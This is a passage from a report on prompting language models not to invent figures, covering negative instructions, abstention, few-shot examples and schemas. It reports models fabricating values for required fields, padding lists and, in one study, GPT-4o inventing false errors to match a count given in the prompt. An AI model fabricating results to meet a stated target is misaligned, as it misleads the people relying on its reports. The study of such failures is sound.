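Two negative wordings, one of them a double negative, did as well as the positive one, while others did badly. Both contain the phrase "exactly N words", which may matter more than the "not". Compliance also varied between positive wordings. In a comparison of nine models, it was 54.9% for the plain positive sentence and 36.7% for a positive sentence with the number at the end, close to the 33.8% for the worst "avoid" wording in the table. When the task was to produce a strictly formatted data file, the "avoid" wording did best, at 21% against 13% for the positive one.

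The evidence fits a modest version of the warning, that prohibitions work less well against something the model was very likely to write anyway, and that clumsy wording makes them worse. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where models followed over 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code and noticeably fewer of those that went against it. The paper adds that "use X" seems easier to follow than "do not use Y", though the reason it gives is only presumed.

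Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, found that small models got worse at spotting false statements when the statements contained "not". This finding concerns how well a model reads negated sentences, which is a different matter from whether it follows a negative prompt. A model could read a negated sentence badly and still obey a simple prohibition.

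### From a forbidden word to an invented number

"Do not invent numbers" names no particular number, so unlike "do not say Paris", it can't make the thing it names more likely, but it adds a bigger danger. Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but hasn't tested this. A rule against invented numbers already forbids a category. Naming the number would be a poor idea anyway, because a model told not to write "$180,000" could obey by writing "$175,000".

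The model can still be very likely to write some number, since a sentence that begins "the pilot saved $" nearly always continues with digits. If Rana's result carries over from single words to whole kinds of word, which nobody has shown, a prohibition will be least effective at this point. The model can follow the prohibition more easily if it never starts the sentence. "Savings: not reported" gives it an alternative, which may be one reason permission to abstain had such a large effect in Moon's tests.

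The bigger difficulty is that the model must be able to tell which figures are invented to obey the rule. It can recognize the word "Paris" by its spelling, but an invented $180,000 looks the same as one from the company's accounts. If the note is in the prompt, the model can at least check the figure against it. When it answers from memory, it needs some estimate of how reliable that memory is.

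Moon's experiments suggest that such estimates exist but that models use them badly. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own earlier answer was correct, and used a set of graded answers to convert its response into a probability. A simple program then kept only the answers with a probability above 50%. These made up 46% of all answers, and 71% of them were right. When the same models could choose to reply "I abstain", they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. By the 50% threshold, the models were far too cautious and gave up many answers worth keeping.

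The program did worse than answering nothing when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, with a threshold of 75%. A model's estimate of its own reliability on well-known facts may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on obscure ones, including many business figures.

Even when a model applies the rule "do not invent numbers", it can still invent one by treating a guess as a recalled figure. It can also apply the rule too broadly and leave out sound figures. Neither problem arises with a ban on the word "Paris", so the backfire studies probably understate how hard the rule about numbers is to follow.

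### The calculated 20%

The briefing's "20% faster", which the model calculated from the note, is a good test of any instruction about figures. Whether the model may write it depends on the wording:

- "Use only figures in the note" rules it out if the model takes the sentence literally.
- "Do not infer" rules it out as well, since a calculation is an inference.
- "Do not speculate" allows it, because nothing about 10 ÷ 50 is speculative.
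- A flagging instruction might lead the model to mark it as unverified, although the reader can check it in seconds.
- A confidence threshold allows it, because the model can be nearly certain of the result.

Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that open-ended rules such as "do not infer" or "do not guess" can make the model apply the rule too broadly and fail at basic logic, arithmetic, or combining facts from different parts of a document. Its example of a bad prompt is "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a report gives revenue of $500,000 and costs of $420,000 but never states the profit, a model that follows this prompt can't answer $80,000. Google recommends telling the model to calculate and draw conclusions only from the supplied text, and not to use outside information.

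The warning is plausible and comes from the model's developer, but Google gives no figures on how often the problem occurs. The same guide contains a sample prompt that could cause the problem, meant for cases where the supplied text should override the model's knowledge of the world. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts" and requires the model to call the information unavailable if the exact answer isn't written in the text. Someone who pasted this prompt above the customer-support note and asked by what percentage response time fell would probably be told that the information is unavailable.

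A prompt that allows calculations can let unsound claims through. A model could multiply the note's 1,240 tickets by the 10-minute fall in median response time and report that the pilot "saved 207 hours". Both inputs come from the note and the multiplication is correct, but the claim is unsound. The total time saved can't be calculated from a fall in the median, because the median reflects little about the slowest and fastest tickets. Response time also measures how long customers wait, not how long staff work. To turn the 207 hours into $180,000, the model would also have to invent a labor cost of about $870 an hour.

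The instruction therefore has to allow arithmetic and let the reader see it. One possible wording is "Use figures from the note, or calculate them from the note and show the calculation. For anything else, write 'not reported'." The response-time line would then read "Median response time fell by 20% (from 50 to 40 minutes)". The model could still claim 207 hours, but a reader who sees "1,240 tickets × 10 minutes" next to the claim has a fair chance of noticing what is wrong with it.

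### What developers advise

AI companies generally advise developers to prefer positive wording. In a help article, OpenAI writes, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". In its example, a prompt for a customer-support agent, OpenAI replaces a capitalized order not to ask for usernames or passwords with a longer instruction that sends the customer to a help page. The word "just" is important because the improved version still tells the agent to refrain from asking for personal information, while also telling it what to do instead.

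Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, gives much the same advice: "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do". But this tip appears in a section on formatting, where the alternative is easy to describe. A user can ask for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding Markdown. The guide's sample prompt for reducing hallucination in programming work opens with a prohibition, "Never speculate about code you have not opened", followed by an instruction to read the file before answering.

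OpenAI's recent guides follow the same practice. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words like "never" for rules without exceptions and to describe how to decide in other cases. Yet its sample prompt for drafting business documents includes a "Do not invent" instruction that covers metrics and customer outcomes, among other things. The prompt tells the model to use placeholders or clearly labeled assumptions when it lacks support for a claim. This combination of prohibition and flagging would suit the customer-support briefing well, where the model could write "Savings: [figure from finance]".

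Placeholders suit drafts that a person will read, but not every task. In a sample prompt for models that operate other software, Anthropic forbids both placeholders and guesses for missing values because a program may treat either as real input.

The companies don't seem very worried about naming what they forbid. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a sample prompt that lists "delve", "leverage" and other stock phrases for the model to avoid. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models, so a backfire effect in a small model like Qwen2.5-7B may not carry over to it. However, neither guide gives test results with this advice, and a company's sample prompt shows only what its staff consider good practice.

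Anthropic recommends giving the reason for a rule. It says, for example, that a ban on ellipses works better if the prompt explains that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. For the briefing, the reason might be that the finance department will check every figure against the note. Google recommends putting negative constraints at the end of the prompt, after the source material and the main task, because Gemini 3 may drop constraints that come too early in a complex request.

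## What tests of negative prompts have found

The largest tests of cautionary prompts were in medicine and used made-up medical terms. Adding one line to the prompt cut hallucination by a third on average and by almost nine-tenths in one model. The few direct tests on figures are much smaller, and their results are less encouraging when the prompt contains no source material.

### Made-up terms in medical cases

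Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested whether six models would accept made-up medical details. They wrote 300 patient cases, had physicians check them, and planted one made-up detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* (2025) gives examples, including a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the planted detail. One chatbot described the nonexistent "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

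Each of the six models answered the 300 cases under three conditions (default settings, a cautionary prompt, and a temperature of 0), for a total of 5,400 answers. Later in 2025, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the planted-detail test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks*. The table combines the two studies. Its second row is a calculation that assumes the published average weights all six models equally.

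| | Hallucination rate by default | With a cautionary prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| The five models other than GPT-4o | 69% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

Of the original six models, GPT-4o did best by default and also improved most with the prompt. According to Medical Economics (2025), a version of DeepSeek did worst, with a default hallucination rate of more than 80%.

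GPT-5 complicates this pattern. By default it accepted the fiction more often than GPT-4o, but with the prompt it did so only a third as often. One possible reason is that newer models follow instructions more closely, so they may take a case at face value by default but become very skeptical when told not to. Two models from one company are too few to settle this, and OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.

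Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement. A lower temperature makes unlikely errors rarer, but if a case mentions serum neurostatin, the most probable continuation may well be a sentence about serum neurostatin, which a lower temperature can't prevent. Short versions of the cases had slightly higher odds of hallucination than long versions with the same medical content.

In the cautionary prompt, the researchers called for "only clinically validated information" and asked the model to "acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating further", according to their own description, quoted by HealthDay. They also reminded the model that the information in the case might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from their institution, Mount Sinai.

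That prompt combines a positive restriction, a request to admit doubt, a ban on speculation, and a hint about the input, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the effect. The hint is the most awkward part because it nearly tells the model what is being tested. "Do not speculate" alone might have had a much smaller effect.

The test also doesn't measure the drawbacks of the caution. Every case contained an invented term, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored a perfect 0%, but it would have been useless to a doctor who ordered a rare but real blood test. A fairer test would also include cases with obscure but real terms and count how often the model doubted them.

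A more recent study, also led by Mount Sinai, tested many more models but counted potentially harmful choices rather than invented facts. Brief safety reminders lowered the share of these choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, as Nordqvist reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (2026). The share fell in 19 of the 20 models. This is good evidence that a short reminder can change the behavior of most models, though the models were responding to prepared clinical instructions.

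### Why these results don't carry over to figures

The fictitious "serum neurostatin" appears in the medical test's prompt, while the $180,000 in the briefing appears nowhere in the customer-support note. To avoid these errors, the model should check the prompt's claims in the medical test but add nothing to the note when it writes the briefing. An instruction to use only the note helps prevent the $180,000 error, but if the note included a fictitious "resolution index" of 88, the same instruction would encourage the model to repeat it.

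A planted term like "serum neurostatin" is also unfamiliar, which may be enough to trigger a warning once the prompt asks for caution. When a savings figure is missing, there is no such cue. The model has to detect the gap in the note while writing, and the number it would put there, such as "35%", looks ordinary because it appears so often in training data.

The medical percentages also can't be compared directly with rates for single figures, because Omar and colleagues gave one verdict per answer and a briefing may contain many figures. If a model has a 5% chance of inventing each of 20 figures in a briefing, independently of the others, the chance that the briefing contains at least one invented figure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

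The two problems can overlap, because a model that accepts serum neurostatin as real may then invent a normal range for it. The medical studies count such an answer as a hallucination but don't separate it from one that invents only words. Their main measure also doesn't distinguish a harmless explanation from a dangerous treatment, a distinction Allaf and Ozcan drew in their orthodontic test.

Readers may also see a 15–30% reduction in hallucination credited to *Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Salesforce program that rewrites prompts automatically. Murthy and colleagues tested the program on mathematical reasoning, question answering, classification, summarization and text generation. The measures they list include accuracy, exact match with a reference answer, fluency and similarity of meaning, but none of them counts hallucinations. A summary of the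 customer-support note could be very similar in meaning to a reference summary and still contain the $180,000. These scores can't support a claim about hallucination, so the 15–30% range is not a usable estimate of a negative prompt's effect.

### Stricter prompts without source material

Lucic's tests involve counting figures directly. One test, from March 2026, compared three increasingly strict prompts on ten topics, with no source material. Clarethium calls the prompts BASIC, STANDARD and PROTOCOL. BASIC contains only a request to analyze the topic. STANDARD adds structural requirements and a request for specific output. PROTOCOL, which Lucic built up over 50 experiments, also requires honesty, evidence and falsifiability in every claim.

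The rates below are for a model from xAI, the maker of Grok. They come from the regeneration test, so they measure the share of figures that changed between runs, not the share that were false. Multiplying the rate by the claim density gives the number of figures per thousand words that changed, which for STANDARD is 0.784 × 32.8 = 25.7.

| | BASIC | STANDARD | PROTOCOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of figures that were unstable | 85.8% | 78.4% | 90.7% |
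| Figures per thousand words | Not reported | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| Unstable figures per thousand words | Unknown | 25.7 | 9.1 |
| Stable figures per thousand words | Unknown | 7.1 | 0.9 |

PROTOCOL removed about 65% of the unstable figures that STANDARD produced, but it also removed 87% of the stable ones. Its readers would see far fewer unstable figures overall, but nearly ten for every stable one, compared with fewer than four under STANDARD. Lucic concludes that prompts control how much a model invents but not whether it invents, and the results for these two prompts support that.

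The calculation is valid only if the rates and densities come from the same runs, which is uncertain because Clarethium doesn't name the model that produced the densities. The files Lucic has published don't resolve this because, according to Clarethium's guide to them, they support only the headline range for unstable figures.

Two of the published rates for STANDARD also differ. The comparison of three prompts gives 78.4% for STANDARD and 85.8% for BASIC, but Clarethium's analysis of the earlier regeneration test gives 85.79% for Grok 4.1 Fast under STANDARD. The match with the BASIC rate may be a coincidence, or someone may have attached a number to the wrong prompt. The main conclusion holds either way. If the true rate for STANDARD is 85.8%, PROTOCOL removed about 68% of the unstable figures and 80% of the stable ones.

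A more serious problem is that the fall in density could by itself have raised the rate. Some figures will appear in all three versions of a document by chance, and so count as stable. Suppose a model picks percentages at random from 20 round values. If each version contains 30 percentages, a given value has a probability of 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785 of appearing in one version and 0.785³ = 0.48 of appearing in all three. With ten percentages, these probabilities drop to 0.40 and 0.06. Of the values that appear at least once, the unstable share rises from 51% to 92%, although the model picks at random in both cases.

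Chance seems to explain many of the repeats in the real data too. Lucic calculated that chance alone would make about 34% of percentages recur in all three versions, but only about 24% did. Most of those were common round numbers attached to different claims. So the increase from 78.4% to 90.7% is weak evidence that demanding honesty makes a model's figures less reliable, because it may only reflect that a text with fewer numbers has fewer accidental repeats.

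Moving from the BASIC prompt to STANDARD lowered the share of unstable figures by about 7 percentage points in the xAI model but raised it by about 10 in Google's Gemini Flash, from roughly 84% to 95%. The Gemini result covers only two topics. On the third, Gemini gave no figures under BASIC and only unstable ones under STANDARD.

STANDARD also looks worse on a different measure. Lucic compared the figures with academic research and classed 33% of those from BASIC as grounded, against 6.7% of those from STANDARD. In the xAI model, the more specific prompt made figures slightly more repeatable but, by this check, much less well founded.

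None of the three prompts is a plain instruction not to invent numbers. STANDARD is closer to the opposite, because a request for specific output gives the model blanks to fill. PROTOCOL includes a request for evidence, which a model with none can appear to meet by making up a study. Lucic suggests that the model did this, filling the slots in its template with invented specifics. In the customer-support briefing, "Support every claim with evidence" is risky above a note that has no cost data, and it shouldn't replace "If the note gives no figure, write 'not reported'."

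### Prohibition and flagging with source material

Prompts that contained the facts gave a clearer result. Lucic gave Grok 4.1 Fast a bulleted sheet of statistics on remote work, internal communication or AI-assisted software development, and asked for an analysis. One version of the prompt asked the model to flag claims that went beyond the sheet. The other, which Lucic calls prohibition, told it to "use only numbers from the source material above" and, if none fit, to make its point "without inventing numbers". That wording combines a positive restriction with a prohibition and tells the model what to write when the sheet has no suitable number.

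A program then checked whether each number in the answer appeared in the sheet. Clarethium reports the rates, the average lengths and the number of sourced figures, and the other entries in the table follow from these. For example, 419 sourced figures and an unsourced rate of 7.71% give a total of 454 figures.

| | Flagging | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6 | 6 |
| Words per document | 771 | 927 |
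| Figures in all | 454 | 630 |
| Figures per thousand words | 98 | 113 |
| Figures not in the sheet | 35 (7.7%) | 10 (1.6%) |
| Figures not in the sheet, per document | 5.8 | 1.7 |

The identity gives a much better result here than it did for PROTOCOL. Claim density and length both rose under prohibition, which would have increased the number of unsourced figures if the rate had stayed the same. But the rate fell to about a fifth, so the number dropped from 5.8 to 1.7 per document. Sourced figures rose from 419 to 620, so the model seems to have replaced its own numbers with numbers from the sheet.

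These densities, roughly one figure for every nine or ten words, are about three times that of STANDARD. The sheets were full of statistics, and the matching program counts every whole number, so the densities in the two experiments are not comparable.

The same comparison on Gemini 3 Flash gave 6.1% for flagging and 1.7% for prohibition. Lucic also reports that a Gemini Pro model produced no unsourced figures under prohibition. The result is less likely to be a fluke because models from two companies agree, but each rate for Grok and Gemini Flash comes from just six documents on the same three topics. One document with a long passage of made-up statistics could account for many of the 35 unsourced figures.

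The comparison also unfairly penalizes the flagging prompt, because the matching program checks only whether a number is in the sheet. It counts a labeled estimate, which the prompt allows, the same as an unlabeled invented figure. A fairer measure would be how many of the 35 figures lacked a label.

Lucic explains the gap by saying that models can't reliably judge their own output, because the same process writes and evaluates each figure. But a model also needs that judgment to obey a prohibition. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to flag figures still allows extra ones, while a prohibition doesn't.

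Some of the improvement may also come from the model leaving out valid calculations, since the prohibition discourages arithmetic on the source. In the customer-support briefing, the prohibition could remove both the invented $180,000 and the valid 20%, and the program would count both removals as improvements.

The test didn't include a prompt that supplied the sheet but gave no instruction about unsourced numbers. In a separate experiment, Lucic added source material to the BASIC prompt, which has no such instruction, and reports that 1.7% of the figures were unsourced. That is close to the 1.6% for prohibition, but the 1.7% came from a self-check, and a matching program put the rate for such documents between 2% and 10%. Prohibition clearly left fewer unsourced figures than flagging, but whether it works better than giving no instruction is still unknown.

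### What caution costs in right answers

The opposite error to inventing a figure is answering "not reported" when the figure was available. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, a test that can detect both errors. It draws on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer and others that do. They ran it on 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which are now old.

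Some of the questions are very close to the problem of invented figures. One is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The question omits the dog's weight, so any definite dose would rest on an invented number. Kirichenko and colleagues made many similar questions from mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

Models often answered anyway. Those with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often made up the missing context and gave a definite final answer, even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain. If that is right, a prompt has to get the model to abstain when it recognizes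 such a problem, but doesn't have to give it new knowledge.

Kirichenko and colleagues score abstention by *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and *precision*, the share of its abstentions that are justified. Suppose a briefing should cover ten items and the note has data on six. A model that writes "not reported" for all ten has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. If it writes "not reported" for two of the four missing items and no others, its recall is 50% and its precision is 100%.

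The models in the test generally abstained with high precision, meaning that they rarely declined to answer without reason. Their recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which they did abstain, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to nearly zero on another, which concerned medical cases. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better. The high precision is promising for negative prompts in one respect, because such models have room to become more cautious before they start to withhold good answers.

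A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) increased abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt can fix what they see as the underlying problem, that models can't reason about uncertainty. They also define abstention broadly enough that an answer with a caveat can count, so the test doesn't distinguish well between a model that withholds a figure and one that states it with a warning. A small language model classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

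High precision under ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee high precision under a strict one. To measure the drawback of a strict prompt, we can count the right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided, using the 2026 results from Kalai and colleagues and from Moon, described earlier. The numbers in the table are per hundred questions.

| Change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
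|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: a plain question instead of a prompt that rewards guessing | 5.8 | 55.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: abstaining when two answers disagree | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Small open models: an "I abstain" option instead of a filter on estimated confidence | 27 | 12 | 2.2 |

The last row follows from Moon's totals. Per hundred questions, there were about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones with the filter, compared with about six right and one wrong with the "I abstain" option.

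The loss from added caution seems to depend on which answers a model drops. GPT-5-mini guessed at almost everything when the prompt rewarded guessing, and most of those guesses had little chance of being right, so it lost few correct answers by giving them up. Moon's filter had already discarded the least promising answers, so any further caution had to remove mostly correct ones.

If extra caution loses 2.2 right answers for each wrong one it prevents, it is worthwhile when a wrong figure does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a right figure does good. That may easily be true of a savings figure that a company uses to decide whether to extend a pilot, but it is unlikely for the number of people at a meeting.

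All three rows concern questions that models answered from memory. Caution should do less harm when the answers are in the prompt, because the model can look for a figure instead of estimating how well it remembers one. Lucic's prohibition test fits this, since the number of sourced figures went up, but the test didn't measure whether the model had left out the figures that mattered most.

A manager can test the instruction by adding a real savings figure to the customer-support note and rerunning the prompt. If the briefing still reads "Savings: not reported", the instruction is too strong.

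## What few-shot examples teach, and what tests of them have found

A worked example shows the model an answer like the one the user wants, rather than describing it as an instruction does. One example can convey several things. It shows the layout, such as one line per item, and the kind of answer, such as a percentage followed by the two figures behind it. A line that reads "not reported" also shows when to abstain. Some examples contain facts that the model needs, such as valid product codes. The example's writer may have meant to show only the layout.

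Brown and colleagues popularized few-shot prompting in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could compete with specially trained models on a range of language tasks after seeing a few examples. Two years later, Min and colleagues gave models classification examples with random labels, and on several tasks the models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, summarize both results and note that the second suggests examples help mainly through their format and the kind of input they show.

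Wrong answers in examples can still make a model's answers worse. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, cite evidence that larger models will follow examples whose labels contradict what they learned in training, while smaller ones cannot. Both findings are reasons to be careful with examples that contain figures. If format has the most influence, examples whose savings line always holds an amount teach the model to put an amount there, whether or not the amounts are right. If content matters too, the model may also copy the amounts.

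### Two example sets for the briefing

Suppose a manager puts two examples above the customer-support note. The table shows two possible sets, which differ only in the second example.

| Example | Note | Savings line in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| First example in both sets | Invoicing pilot: 4 weeks, 800 invoices, handling time down from 30 minutes to 27, $45,000 saved | "Savings: $45,000" |
| Second example in the filled set | Returns pilot: 8 weeks, 2,100 returns, refund time down from 8 days to 6, $62,000 saved | "Savings: $62,000" |
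| Second example in the mixed set | The same returns pilot, with no cost data | "Savings: not reported" |

In the filled set, a dollar sign follows "Savings:" in both examples, so when the model reaches that word in the customer-support briefing, it is very likely to write a dollar sign and then digits. Both amounts come from the notes, but the examples fit the rule "always give an amount" just as well as the rule "give the amount in the note". Only an example whose note gives no savings amount can distinguish the two rules, and the mixed set has one.

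A model could still learn the wrong rule from the mixed set. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists known biases in how models use examples, including favoring the most common label, favoring the most recent label, and copying words from the examples. In the mixed set, "not reported" comes last, so a model might repeat it even if the new note contained a savings figure. Adding a third example with a real amount after the other two would make that less likely. A set in which every savings line reads "not reported" would be as one-sided as the filled set.

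Examples can also show the model how to handle the calculated 20%, so the manager doesn't have to write an awkward instruction explaining the difference between calculating and speculating. If the first briefing says "Handling time fell by 10% (from 30 minutes to 27)", it shows that the model may do arithmetic on the note and should include the inputs.

Writing "not reported" is also better than dropping the savings line from a briefing, because a tester can't tell whether a missing line means the model abstained or omitted the item by mistake. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, distinguishes fields the model explicitly marks as empty from fields missing from its answer.

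Published comparisons of filled and mixed sets are hard to find, at least for invented figures, so the support for mixed sets comes from this reasoning and from tests of related problems.

### How a slot invites a figure

A template, though often confused with an example, is an empty form, such as "Savings: ____", which shows the layout but no answer. An output schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each can hold. A developer can put the schema in the prompt, where the model may fail to follow it, or enforce it with software that blocks any token that would break it. If an enforced schema requires a number for savings, the model cannot write "not reported" in that field.

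Examples, templates and schemas all create a slot that the model is likely to fill. The clearest evidence comes from schemas. *PhantomFill* (2026) describes a test that asked models for values that could not be determined from the input. The same request came in three forms: free text, a schema that allowed a value such as "unknown", and a schema with required fields and no such value. With the last form, all nine open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up a value every time.

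That result is unsurprising, because the models had no honest way to fill in the schema. It is more worrying that all nine open models still made up values in 60% to 100% of trials when the schema let them decline, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. In Moon's tests, by contrast, small models abstained on most questions once the prompt told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The difference may be that Moon asked plain questions, whereas a schema looks like a form to be completed.

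*PhantomFill* also reports that for four of six models, an instruction that had reduced invention in free text made no difference when the model had to fill in a required field. If a manager tests a prohibition in a chat window and then hands the prompt to a developer, who adds a schema with a required savings field, the prohibition may stop working without anyone noticing.

*Padding to k* (2026) measured what happens when a prompt or schema asks for a minimum number of items from a document. Six of eight open models lengthened their lists to reach the number, as did the hosted models in all nine runs. Most of the extra items were real text from the document that didn't belong in the list, rather than inventions. Allowing "N/A" as an entry while still enforcing the minimum cut the padding only from 90.1% to 51.0%.

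The equivalent in the customer-support briefing would be "Savings: 10 minutes per ticket". The 10 minutes are calculated correctly from the note, but they are a fall in median response time, not a saving.

The living review *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, which covers software for extracting data from medical papers, includes reports of models making up participant numbers when given no examples. It also includes reports of models trained on papers about randomized trials inventing details typical of such trials when given a paper on a different kind of study. The second case resembles the filled set, because the training papers had taught the models what to expect in each slot. The review covers publications only up to 2024 and doesn't give a rate for these errors.

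### Copied numbers

A filled example also puts specific numbers into the prompt, and the model could copy one of them. The customer-support briefing would then include "Savings: $45,000", an amount from the invoicing pilot. How often this happens with business figures is unknown, but two studies measured something similar.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words to separate copying from following a rule. In a typical prompt, "big" adds the ending *-or* to a word, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt gives *zud-or-um* as the "big one" form of *zud*, and the model must then produce the "big many" form of *wug*. The rules give *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the ending of the closest example is more likely to answer *wug-or-um*.

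Six of the 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the probability that the two answers shared. Eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rules. Removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely, but removing unrelated lines had little effect.

They also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. At first the closest example had the most influence on the choice between the two answers. The word in the question, such as "many", overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. The model thus became sensitive to the new request well before it could answer correctly. It did no better than chance at picking the right answer until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write it unaided only at about 3.6 trillion.

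For the briefing, the risk is that the model copies the $45,000 from the invoicing pilot, as a copying model does with *zud*. But the result doesn't show how often models would copy a savings figure, because they chose between two prepared answers, one of which was always right. When the note has no savings figure, the prompt contains no right number for the model to give instead of the $45,000.

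Dekun Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested actual numbers. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors. Some prompts stated how many errors the passage contained, and Yang set that number two too high or two too low. (For a passage with five errors, the model would read that it had exactly seven, or exactly three.)

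The number in the high prompt was four more than the number in the low prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high prompt than with the low one, and they repeated the high number exactly in 93% to 100% of their answers. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were too low under every prompt, so their steadiness doesn't make these models more accurate.

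In one case, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in a passage. When the prompt said there were six, it reached six by repeating the real error and adding five false ones. For four of the false ones, it reported a space before a punctuation mark where the text had none. It still missed the other three real errors.

These numbers came from the instruction, which gave a reason to treat them as correct. An example about an invoicing pilot is no evidence that the customer-support pilot saved $45,000, so Yang's rates probably overstate the risk from examples. The rates still show that a number in the prompt can almost completely determine a number in the answer, and that some models invent supporting details.

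The manager can make copying easy to detect by using an unusual amount in the example, such as $45,370, which is very unlikely to appear in a new briefing by chance. The matching program must compare the briefing with the customer-support note alone. If it searches the whole prompt, it will find $45,370 in the example and pass it as a sourced figure.

### Examples for surgical codes

The most favorable result for examples comes from hospital billing. German hospitals record each operation with standard procedure codes, which affect how much the hospital is paid. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to assign these codes to 100 reports of surgery for one type of brain tumor (*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*). They ran each report in a new chat under five conditions and kept the first answer.

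In the first condition, GPT-5 had only the report and the instructions. In the others, it also received the official catalog of codes, a set of written coding rules, a list of examples, or all three. The examples were phrases from 50 other reports, each with the code it had led to. The last column of the table is the total mistakes minus the hallucinations.

| Added to the prompt | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinations | Other mistakes |
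|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 105 | 27 |
| Catalog of codes | 44 | 51 | 27 |
| Written rules | 79 | 8 | 13 |
| Example phrases with codes | 70 | 2 | 33 |
| All three | 86 | 6 | 8 |

With the examples, hallucinations fell from 105 to 2 and accuracy rose from 44% to 70%. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. But the examples did not reduce the other mistakes, which include codes that GPT-5 left out. The written rules cut those by about half.

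The study is too small to establish that examples work better against hallucination or that rules work better for accuracy. Chance could explain the difference in accuracy (*p* = 0.188) and, less easily, the difference in hallucinations (*p* = 0.057). The rules did produce fewer mistakes in total (*p* = 0.034), but the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, so they advise caution with results near the usual threshold of 0.05.

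The published counts for the first condition are also inconsistent. The paper lists 44 correct and 66 wrong reports, but there were only 100 reports. The catalog has the same problem. If the 66 is right, the examples raised accuracy from 34% instead of 44%, and the gain was larger than reported. The counts add up in the other three conditions, and the hallucination totals don't depend on this figure.

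The result doesn't carry over directly to savings figures, whatever the true starting point. A procedure code is an identifier, like a telephone number, so it doesn't measure anything and nobody can calculate it from other codes. Lehmann and colleagues counted both nonexistent codes and real codes attached to the wrong procedure as hallucinations. A list of phrases with their correct codes helps with both.

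The list therefore supplied the answers as well as showing what they should look like. The catalog condition gives some idea of how much the codes alone contributed. Giving GPT-5 every valid code roughly halved the hallucinations but didn't raise accuracy. GPT-5 may have had trouble finding or interpreting the right entry in 662 pages of bare descriptions. The short list, which connected the surgeons' own phrases to codes, was much more useful.

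This makes the list closer to a glossary than to the worked examples in the customer-support prompt, which would pair a whole note with a whole briefing. A glossary works because the same procedures recur across operations, whereas the savings from a new pilot are specific to it, so earlier briefings can't contain them. The equivalent for the manager would be a table of real labor costs, which would be source material.

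### When examples make answers worse

Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, found the opposite effect in many models. Each model read the title and summary of a medical paper and decided whether it reported a relationship between a particular pathogen and a particular disease. The researchers tested 16 models, 11 of them general and five with extra training in reasoning, using zero, three and six examples.

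Their main score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of real relationships the model recognized and the share of unrelated pairs it rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the general models.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
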